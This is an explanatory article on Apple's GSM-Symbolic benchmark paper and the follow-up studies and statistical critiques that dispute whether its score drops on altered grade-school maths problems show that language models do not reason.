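# Apple's GSM-Symbolic paper and the dispute over whether language models reason

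## What did the paper test, and what did it report?

In the October 2024 preprint *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues introduced a benchmark (a standard test) of the same name. It checks whether language models still solve grade-school maths problems after the names and numbers in them change. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text they receive. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that most models scored lower when the numbers changed, and lower again when the problems grew longer or contained an irrelevant remark. From this they conjectured that the models of the time were reproducing solution steps resembling those in their training data rather than reasoning.

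Five of the six authors worked at Apple: Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Oncel Tuzel, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. The sixth, Hooman Shahrokhi of Washington State University, contributed as an Apple intern. The final version of *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It softened a few claims and added a definition of reasoning.

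### GSM8K and the contamination worry

The benchmark is built from GSM8K, a public set of maths word problems from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write about 8,500 problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The team estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors, and it avoided problems that shared a template or differed only in superficial details.

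GSM8K was hard for language models in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, on it. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of the problems. Less than three years later, the best models scored above 95%, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024).

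GSM8K scores may have risen so fast partly because of data contamination. The test is public and much training text comes from the web, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before it is tested. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K for number of steps, size of answer and human solve rate. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models showed almost no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as expected if they had partly memorised it, though the correlation was modest.

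Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of a set of problems it could not have seen. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contaminated models can reason, but less well than their GSM8K scores imply.

GSM1k's creators kept its questions private so that they would not end up in models' training data, which meant that other researchers could not experiment with them. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted a public test with adjustable difficulty that could generate new questions on demand.

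### How a problem becomes a template

The paper's worked example starts from a GSM8K problem about toys. Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. How many balls came in the tube? If T is the number of balls, then 31 + 8 + 9 + T = 62, so 48 + T = 62 and T = 14.

To make a template, an annotator swaps the particulars for variables. "Sophie" becomes a slot that a program fills from a list of names, and "nephew" a slot that can hold nephew, cousin or brother. The three toy counts become x, y and z, each with a range of 5 to 100. The total gets a range of 100 to 500 and the answer a range of 85 to 200. One condition ties the numbers together:

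x + y + z + answer = total

Without that condition, a random draw would nearly always produce a problem whose recorded answer was wrong. Many other templates also need a divisibility condition, so that quantities such as the number of muffins are whole numbers. The written solution uses the same variables, so every instance includes a correct worked solution. For example, if x = 40, y = 25, z = 35 and the answer is 120, the total is 220, and the solver has to solve 100 + T = 220 to get T = 120.

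A program then confirmed that no original value remained in the template, that the original values met the conditions, and that they led to the original answer. People read ten random instances of each template. After testing all the models, the team rechecked any question that fewer than two had answered correctly.

The original problem's total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below the ranges printed in the toy template, so every instance has a bigger total and a bigger answer than the original.

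### Fifty tests of a hundred questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues randomly picked 100 problems from the GSM8K test set, made a template from each, and generated 50 questions from each template. They treated the resulting 5,000 questions as 50 tests of 100, each with one question from every template. A model therefore receives 50 scores, and the researchers can look at the spread as well as the average.

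GSM-Symbolic used eight-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains eight GSM8K problems with step-by-step solutions, followed by the new problem and an instruction to think step by step. Writing out the steps makes a large difference on these problems. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 model to give only the final answer, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. The models also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, so chance played no part in the choice of words. OpenAI's o1 models were an exception because their interface did not offer that setting.

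The results table covers 25 models. Twenty-one are models that anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters: Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama 3 and several from Mistral. The other four are OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. The two o1 models were early ones that OpenAI had trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. All 25 models were available in 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

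The 25 rows seem to contain only 20 distinct results. Seven models appear in both a basic version and a version trained further to follow instructions. For five of them, the two versions have identical GSM-Symbolic averages and spreads, to the last printed digit. The two versions of Llama3-8b, for example, both average 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original questions. These matches are unlikely to be coincidence. It looks more like one run was entered twice for each of the five models.

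### Changed names and numbers

Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 88.0% of the 100 original questions and averaged 82.1% on GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Ten of the 25 rows in the results table show a bigger fall than Phi-3.5-mini's. These falls weren't limited to weak models. Google's Gemma2-9b-it dropped from 87.0% to 79.1%, and Phi-3-medium from 89.0% to 82.5%. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores across the 50 tests were also about 15 points apart, even though the steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same.

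Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but this depends on the baseline. Every model in their chart of score drops scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions. Compared with their scores on the 100 questions that the templates came from, which seems the fairer baseline, Llama3-8b-instruct scored 0.6 points higher on GSM-Symbolic and o1-mini 1.5 points higher.

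For six models the team also changed names and numbers separately:

| Model | 100 original questions | Names changed | Numbers changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
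| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, which rose for five of the six models. Changing only the numbers had a larger effect. Four models lost between 2.7 and 5.3 points, while Phi-3-medium's score didn't change and Llama3-8b-instruct's rose slightly. According to the preprint's abstract, the performance of "all models" declines when only the numbers change; the conference version dropped the word "all".

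Arithmetic errors may account for some of the drop in accuracy when the numbers change. The GSM-Symbolic templates produce more three-digit answers than GSM8K contains, because the team had to widen the number ranges slightly to get enough valid instances. To measure the effect, the team checked each equation in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over a solution of four equations, where any error spoils the answer, that difference lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell by eight points, so arithmetic can explain part of the fall but not most of it. Other researchers later disputed whether falls of this size exceed what chance would produce.

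### Longer problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues next varied the number of clauses in each problem. In one example, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The easier version, GSM-M1, removes the second rate, so the answer is 60 × $0.60, or $36. GSM-P1 adds a third rate to the original problem, $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes. The call then costs $6 for the first ten minutes, $7.50 for the next fifteen and $10.50 for the last thirty-five, or $24 in all. GSM-P2 also includes a 25% discount on any bill above $10, which brings the answer to $18.

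| Model | GSM-M1 | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

These effects are much larger than those of new names and numbers. With two extra clauses, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's fell about seven points, nearly all of it after the second clause was added. Arithmetic errors cannot explain drops like Gemma2-9b-it's. The model still got 97.1% of its individual equations right on GSM-P2. At that rate, even a ten-equation solution would have no arithmetic errors about three-quarters of the time, but the model scored 41.8%.

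But o1-preview's score hardly changed, and was slightly higher on GSM-P2 than on GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge its strong results at every level of difficulty but still argue that it shares the other models' limitations. Their evidence is GSM-NoOp, their test with irrelevant clauses, where o1-preview's score dropped to 77.4%.

The researchers also argue that accuracy falls faster and faster as clauses are added, while the number of reasoning steps grows steadily, and that this fits the idea that the models are not reasoning formally. The

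 acceleration is real for most of the models in the table. Phi-3.5-mini kept 94% of its score between GSM-M1 and GSM-Symbolic, 79% of the remainder when the next clause was added, and 69% of what was left after the last, whereas a fixed risk of error per clause would give the same proportion each time. But the clauses are not equal. In the phone example, the final clause requires testing a condition and applying a percentage, which is more work than multiplying by another rate. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that one more clause need not mean exactly one more step, which considerably weakens their argument.

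The team tried two ways to improve scores on GSM-P2 using problems from the easier GSM-P1. For five models, they replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with examples from GSM-P1, and scores on GSM-P2 did not improve. They then gave Phi-3.5-mini further training on 10,000 GSM-P1 problems, generated from 50 templates that did not appear in the test. Its score on GSM-P1 rose slightly, but its score on GSM-P2 fell.

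Mirzadeh and colleagues take this to suggest that more training data will not improve the reasoning of language models, but they add that the question needs further research. That caveat deserves more weight than the suggestion, because the training run used one small model and 50 problem types at a single level of difficulty, and o1-preview's scores on GSM-P2 already showed that a model could be built to do well on those problems.

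### From the scores to the hypothesis

The conference version of GSM-Symbolic defines logical reasoning as a process in which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Requiring novelty separates reasoning from remembering a solution or imitating steps met before. The paper also refers to formal reasoning, which means applying the steps correctly whatever the surface details of the problem. It contrasts reasoning with pattern matching, in which a model finds the closest thing in its training data and reproduces the steps that went with it. The paper grants that models can go beyond rote copying and match fairly abstract patterns of steps, but maintains that this still falls short of reasoning.

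The argument from the scores to this hypothesis is roughly that a formal reasoner applies the same steps to every instance of a template, so new names and numbers should not change its score. Language models' scores do change, so on this argument the models are not reasoning formally. Pattern matching would explain the results, because a changed problem is less like anything in the training data and a longer problem is harder to match. As Mirzadeh and colleagues put the first premise in a later revision of the preprint, a "true reasoner" who solves a problem should solve every renamed version of it, and one who fails it should fail them all.

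The scores are the only measurements in GSM-Symbolic. The paper presents its proposed mechanism as a hypothesis and relies on earlier research to support it, such as a finding that models do better on terms that occur more often in their training data. The researchers did not look inside any model or search training data for near-copies of the questions that models answered correctly.

Contamination complicates the inference, and GSM-Symbolic itself offers it as a possible explanation of the same drop. A model that had memorised a handful of the 100 original questions and worked out the others properly would also score lower on fresh instances, but the drop would not be evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. The results on longer problems largely avoid this difficulty because they compare one set of new questions with another. However, those results could also arise because longer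 problems are harder, and a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them on harder problems.

The definition does not specify how novel a goal has to be. A toy problem with a new combination of numbers is new in one sense, and GPT-4o solved about 95% of such problems. GSM1k's problems were entirely new, and Zhang and colleagues treated success on them as evidence that models do reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues required consistency, so they gave failures more weight than successes. In the preprint, they also predicted that the same weaknesses would probably be more pronounced on harder mathematics, since GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic. They left that sentence out of the conference version.

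## Do changed names and numbers show that models were not reasoning?

### How far scores vary by chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it noteworthy that a model's score varied at all across the 50 tests. Yet any solver that makes occasional mistakes will score differently on different tests. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, it will solve 80 out of 100 on average, but perhaps 76 on one test and 84 on another. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. For N independent questions, each with a probability p of a correct answer, the standard deviation of the score is

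√(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.8 and N = 100, this comes to 0.04, or four points.

In all 25 rows of the results table, the spread on GSM-Symbolic is smaller than the formula predicts. For Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82.1%, the predicted standard deviation is 3.8 points and the actual one is 3.4. For Gemma2-9b-it, the prediction is 4.1 and the actual figure is 3.0. Phi-3.5-mini's 15-point gap between best and worst is ordinary too, since the highest and lowest of 50 random draws typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart.

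The observed spreads are smaller because every test contains one question from each template. A model that always solved 80 of the templates and never solved the other 20 would score 80% every time. Real models have a spread between zero and the value the formula gives.

In a blog post a month after the preprint appeared, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) raised the objection about expected variation. They later published a version as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* in the ICLR conference's collection, ICLR Blogposts.

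The objection also applies to the most quoted number from the dispute. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a summary by the Apple paper's senior author, Mehrdad Farajtabar, which said that "changing names can alter results by ~10%". The 10% is a gap between one set of names and another. Average scores mostly rose slightly when only the names changed. For a model that averages 89%, the formula would allow a gap of about 14 points between the best and worst of 50 tests.

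Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so if a model's score changes when only the names do, the new names must have changed some of its answers. The two sides dispute whether occasional changes like these, which correct some answers and make others wrong, are evidence that the model isn't reasoning.

### One fall, two tests

A fall in average accuracy would be stronger evidence than a spread in accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini fell 5.9 points, from 88.0% on the 100 original questions to 82.1% on GSM-Symbolic. Whether this fall is statistically significant depends on how precise the 88.0% is assumed to be.

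Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact, so the only uncertainty is in the average of the 50 new scores. The standard error of that average (its standard deviation) is 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points. The fall in score is about 12 times as large, which would almost never happen by chance.

A two-sample test also accounts for the uncertainty in the 88.0% score, which comes from only 100 questions. The formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points for that score and 0.5 points for the average over 5,000 new questions. The standard error of the difference is then 3.3 points, so the fall is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. This is only an illustration, because it treats all the questions as independent even though the old and new ones share templates.

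The one-sample test is suitable for checking whether the model does better on those 100 exact texts than on the average new version, but almost any set of questions would differ from that average. Phi-3.5-mini would typically score more than about one point above or below 82.1% on about three-quarters of the 50 generated tests, and each of those would count as significantly different too. The test therefore cannot show that the originals are special.

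Ivanova and colleagues compared the two scores for each model with Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic: Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2. Llama3-8b did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

Two of those four results, the ones for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, rely on suspect entries. Both are among the base models listed with the same GSM-Symbolic averages as their instruction-tuned versions.

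The 21 other results don't rule out a fall, because with only 100 original questions, a two-sample test will usually miss one of less than about nine points. Fisher's test also doesn't account for the shared templates, which makes it even less likely to detect a fall. Gemma2-9b-it is not among the three, even though its original score was 2.6 standard deviations above the average of its 50 new tests.

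In the ICLR Blogposts version, Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores fell as a group. They used one model from each of seven families, because related models tend to behave alike. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They called this weak evidence of a fall.

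### Apple's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered their critics in the appendices of the conference version. They conceded that under the critics' assumptions "our results would likewise be statistically non-significant", but they rejected those assumptions. In their view, an ideal reasoner either understands a problem or doesn't, rather than having an 80% chance of solving each one. It should therefore get the same result on every renamed version of a problem, and its score should have a standard deviation of zero.

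They illustrate this with a pupil who has mastered grade-school maths but not high-school maths. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the pupil scores ten out of twenty every time, so it would be misleading to say the pupil has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

This is a fair criticism of the simple formula, which treats all questions alike. But it changes the question from whether scores fell to whether answers were perfectly consistent. Imperfect consistency is evidence against reasoning only if reasoners are nearly perfectly consistent. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that people make slips but believe, without offering measurements, that the resulting variation is extremely small on problems this simple.

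A later study shows how demanding the standard is. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on the original questions and all 50 new versions of each. The most consistent model, Gemma2-27b-it, got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong for 56% of the templates. The figure was 33% for Phi-3.5-mini and 10% for Gemma-7b.

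These models clearly do not behave like the ideal reasoner, but a careful person wouldn't either. Someone who understood every problem but slipped at random on one question in a hundred would have a perfect record on only about 60% of the templates (0.99^51 ≈ 0.6). The ideal reasoner's standard also counts some correct answers as failures of consistency. A model that gets the original question wrong and then solves all 50 new versions violates the standard 50 times.

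### What the rerun found

The rerun also helps to settle the suspect entries:

| Model | Apple, original questions | Apple, GSM-Symbolic | Rerun, original questions | Rerun, GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

In the rerun, Gemma-7b's 24-point fall disappeared, and Llama3-8b's 14-point rise became a fall of nearly eight points. Apple's table gives the same average for both versions of each model, and that average is much closer to the rerun's result for the instruction-tuned version.

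Długosz and colleagues suggest that changes in the models since 2024 or small differences in the prompt could explain why their scores differ from Apple's. Duplicated entries in Apple's table look like a better explanation for the largest differences. The two studies' GSM-Symbolic averages differ most, by 18 to 27 points, for the base versions of four models, and in Apple's table the results for each of these match those for its instruction-tuned version. For the other 16 models, the two studies agree to within about eight points. Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 are therefore the only models for which the significant differences reported by Ivanova and colleagues look sound.

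For their own significance tests, Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates a separate difficulty for each template. This lets it compare a new question with the original it came from, which Fisher's test cannot. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the regression up to 2,000 times for each language model, each time on a new random sample of the templates.

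Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20, and the fall was statistically significant for eight. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive even if there were no real differences. Długosz and colleagues also report p-values with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to keep the risk of even one false positive below 5%. With that correction, only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remains significant.

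The correction shows which individual models can be singled out with confidence, but it gives little evidence about whether models in general did slightly worse. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which looks like a real tendency. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be a little easier than their new versions, many models' scores would have fallen together.

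### Larger numbers and memorised answers

The original problems were probably easier. Ivanova and colleagues pointed to the published toy template, in which the total and the answer are always larger than in the original problem. They tested Phi-3.5-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct on plain additions and estimated how often each would get all three of the template's calculations right. They predicted 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. The difference for Llama3-8b-instruct was only 0.8 percentage points.

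The estimate probably understates how well Phi-3.5-mini does arithmetic. The model scored 88.0% on the original questions and 82.1% on the new ones, so if the estimate held for every template, nearly all its mistakes would come from arithmetic rather than from misunderstanding the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium were almost perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits, though they did not run this test on Phi-3.5-mini.

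Apple's researchers also wrote that the range of numbers did not increase significantly overall. Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from all the questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones in GSM-Symbolic. They then added a measure of number size to their regression for the eight models whose accuracy had fallen significantly. The fall was no longer significant for four of these models, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance in those cases.

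That conclusion is stronger than the estimates support. The regression compares the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds on a new question were 0.33 times those on the original, and 0.59 times after adjusting for number size, so number size seems to explain about half of the effect on the regression's logarithmic scale. But for Gemma-2b the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the fall in odds remained. Its p-value was already close to the 5% threshold, and this small reduction in the effect was enough to raise it from 0.030 to 0.081.

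Comparing tests that changed only the names with tests that changed only the numbers gives better evidence that new numbers matter. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 88.6% with new names and 83.1% with new numbers. If each average covers 5,000 questions, as in the paper's main experiment, this 5.5-point difference is far too large to be chance on these templates, and the small number of original questions doesn't affect the comparison. Four of the other five models also did better with new names than with new numbers, by 2.8 to 4.7 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues present this contrast as one of their main findings.

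However, the comparison cannot show why new numbers were harder. Changing the numbers introduces larger ones and also changes the answer. A model that had memorised the answer to a GSM8K question could still get it right if only Sophie's name changed, but not if the number of toys did. The paper hypothesises that models copy familiar solution steps, but data contamination would produce the same pattern.

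Contamination may partly explain Phi-2's large fall. Zhang and colleagues found that Phi-2 lost six points on problems written from scratch, far fewer than the 20 it lost in the rerun, although the two studies used different questions and prompts. To separate the explanations, researchers would need templates made from problems that no model had seen, with new numbers of the same size as the old ones.

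Some wrong answers could also be due to faulty templates. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, rebuilt the templates in 15 languages and checked automatically that the original values reproduced the original question and met the template's conditions. They also reviewed every template on which a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, made a mistake. In one, the question was how much more likely a person was to roll a number above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be 25 percentage points or, as a ratio, 200%. A model that answered 200 would be marked wrong despite a defensible reading. Enevoldsen and colleagues added an instruction to answer in percentage points.

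### Different models, different weaknesses

Długosz and colleagues next changed the prompt for the eight models with significant falls. One version reworded the example solutions, and another laid them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In two more, the models wrote short Python programs and the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the fall was not significant with any of these prompts.

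The likely explanation differed by model. Phi-2 still scored lower on the new questions with both ordinary-language prompts, but its scores on the old and new questions were close when it wrote programs. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign of weak arithmetic. Gemma-2b's score still fell with the reworded examples but not with the headings, which they suggest helped it track which number belonged to which object. Llama3-8b's score on the original questions dropped from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and 16% with the headings, and it often gave no answer at all. It seems to have had trouble following an unfamiliar format while solving a problem. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were reproducing learned patterns.

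These diagnoses are tentative, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge. A fall may be significant with one prompt and not with another even though its size hardly differs, and Phi-3.5-mini's p-value with one of the programming prompts was 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Their account of Phi-2 also fits poorly with their regression, in which most of its fall remained after the adjustment for number size. But the variety of results counts against a single explanation for all the falls. Even if the account of Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b is right, it covers only two of the 20 models.

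### Whether added clauses are better evidence

The results on longer problems avoid the main statistical weakness because they compare large sets of new questions with each other. Accuracy fell as clauses were added to the problems. Scores also became more variable, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that pattern matching had become harder.

Ivanova and colleagues replied that greater variability follows from lower accuracy. In the formula, the spread is widest when a model gets half the questions right and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. A model that falls from 90% towards 50% should therefore become more variable, whatever the reason for its mistakes. The weaker models are a good test because they were already below 50%, where the formula predicts that the spread will narrow as accuracy falls. Mistral-7b-v0.1 went from 17.4% on GSM-P1 to 5.5% on GSM-P2, and its standard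 deviation fell from 4.8 points to 2.6. If variability measured how hard pattern matching had become, the standard deviation should have risen.

However, the formula does not explain all the variation in scores. For 100 independent questions the standard deviation cannot exceed five points, but on GSM-P2 it was 6.0 for Gemma2-9b-it and 6.3 for Phi-3.5-mini. Perhaps those tests had fewer than 100 questions, or some tests were harder overall than others, but neither would be much evidence about whether the models were reasoning.

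The fall in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Ivanova and colleagues point out that longer problems need more calculations, so even a model that understood every problem would make more arithmetic errors. But Gemma2-9b-it got about 97% of its calculations right on the GSM-P2 problems and solved only 41.8% of them, so it failed far more often than arithmetic errors could explain.

Most of Gemma2-9b-it's mistakes must therefore have come from choosing the wrong calculations. Ivanova and colleagues say that working out which operations a word problem requires is reasoning, but carrying them out is not. By their own definition, the model's mistakes were mostly failures of reasoning. But it chose the right operations on at least four problems in ten, so these failures do not show that it never reasoned.

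## Do irrelevant clauses show that models do not understand the problem?

The statistical objections hardly weaken the GSM-NoOp results. Mirzadeh and colleagues built this dataset by adding to GSM-Symbolic templates a statement that seems relevant but does not change the answer. The name is short for "no operation", because the statement requires no extra calculation. Scores still fell by far more than chance could explain. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the 100 original questions. Researchers still disagree about what the mistakes mean.

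### Small kiwis and last year's prices

In the paper's best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is his total for the three days, 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included similar problems in which such a remark did require subtraction. Similarly, they noticed that models tended to turn discounts into multiplication whatever the context.

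The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, made a stranger mistake. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. How much should he pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year? The listed prices are current, so the bill is $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. But o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what the items would have cost last year.

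| Model | Full GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Fall from full GSM8K | Fall from GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 89.7 | 88.3 | 30.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 29.1 | 28.5 |
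| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |

The headline figures are drops in accuracy of 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini and 17.5 for o1-preview, both measured from the full GSM8K test. GSM-Symbolic is a better baseline because a GSM-NoOp problem is a GSM-Symbolic problem with a clause added. Using it reduces these large drops by only two or three points, so the choice of baseline matters much less here than it did for changed names and numbers.

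Harrison Dupré's Futurism article, *Top “Reasoning” AI Models Can be Brought to Their Knees*, gave the range as 17.5 to 65.7 percent and did not mention the baseline. These figures are percentage points. Phi-3-mini lost more than three-quarters of its score. The results table also includes falls smaller than 17.5 points. The two versions of Gemma2b lost only seven or eight points, but they had started at just 12.1%.

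Researchers knew before 2024 that irrelevant text could mislead language software. Marcus pointed out that Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had run a similar study, with similar results, in 2017. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues credit Freda Shi and colleagues with first showing the effect in large language models, in 2023. Shi's team added a single irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy improved when they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, or told the model to ignore irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that GSM-NoOp exposed a deeper problem that better prompts would not solve.

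### Examples that did not help

The paper's evidence for this came from two further tests, which changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. In the first, all eight were solved versions of the question the model had to answer, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, so the prompt showed the correct steps eight times. For the models in the main comparison, scores still stayed within a standard deviation of the earlier result. In the second test, the examples were other GSM-NoOp problems, each solved without using its irrelevant clause. Llama3-8B's score did not change, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

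The first result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that models match patterns by copying familiar steps, because the prompt showed the right steps eight times and the models still did something else. Ivanova and colleagues remarked that the results might suggest the models struggle to match patterns within a prompt. The result also fits a solver who assumes the extra clause is there for a reason, since only that clause sets the last question apart from the eight before it.

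The second result is evidence against the models being that kind of solver, because eight examples in a row had shown that such details could be ignored. But the paper describes this result for only two small models, and they may have been poor at learning from examples.

A few models that were much weaker on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic did far better on GSM-NoOp after seeing solved versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this "a very notable observation", but they conclude that language models struggle even with several examples of the same question, and they make no exception for these models. They also conclude that further training would not easily fix the weakness, but their training experiment used longer problems rather than problems with irrelevant clauses.

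### Does every detail in a word problem matter?

The main objection to GSM-NoOp is that a sensible solver might use the extra clause too. School maths problems usually include only the numbers that the answer needs, so a solver might assume that the five small kiwis affect the answer. The word "but" also suggests that they should be counted differently from the rest.

Pupils rely on this convention as well. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review by researchers in mathematics education, describes shortcuts in which solvers ignore the real situation and go straight to the given numbers. These shortcuts often work on standard problems, which take a simple operation or two, but fail when the solver has to consider how things would go in reality. A pupil who answered 185 would have followed the conventions of school maths without thinking much about the situation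 described. The models' habit is therefore a human one, but this is only a partial defence, because the review treats the shortcut as a superficial way to solve a problem.

Ambiguity can excuse an answer only if some reasonable reading of the question makes the answer correct. The kiwi problem has such a reading, though a strained one, because 185 is the number of kiwis that weren't undersized. Another published example is harder to judge. Ten sourdough loaves cost $9 each and ten muffins cost $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, since giving food away does not change what it cost. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference in value between the seven loaves and eight muffins left over. The "if" makes the donation look like a condition the solver should apply.

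By contrast, o1-preview got the problem about Liam's shopping wrong, because no sensible reading leads to its answer of $261.90. The question asks what Liam should pay now, and Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the prices it gives, which total $291, are current ones. A reader who mistook them for last year's prices would get a higher total, about $323.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the model's mistakes were of this kind, because Apple never released the GSM-NoOp dataset. The model failed 22.6% of the GSM-NoOp problems, compared with 7.3% of those in GSM-Symbolic. The paper also gives no human scores on the same problems, which would have shown whether the clauses mislead people too.

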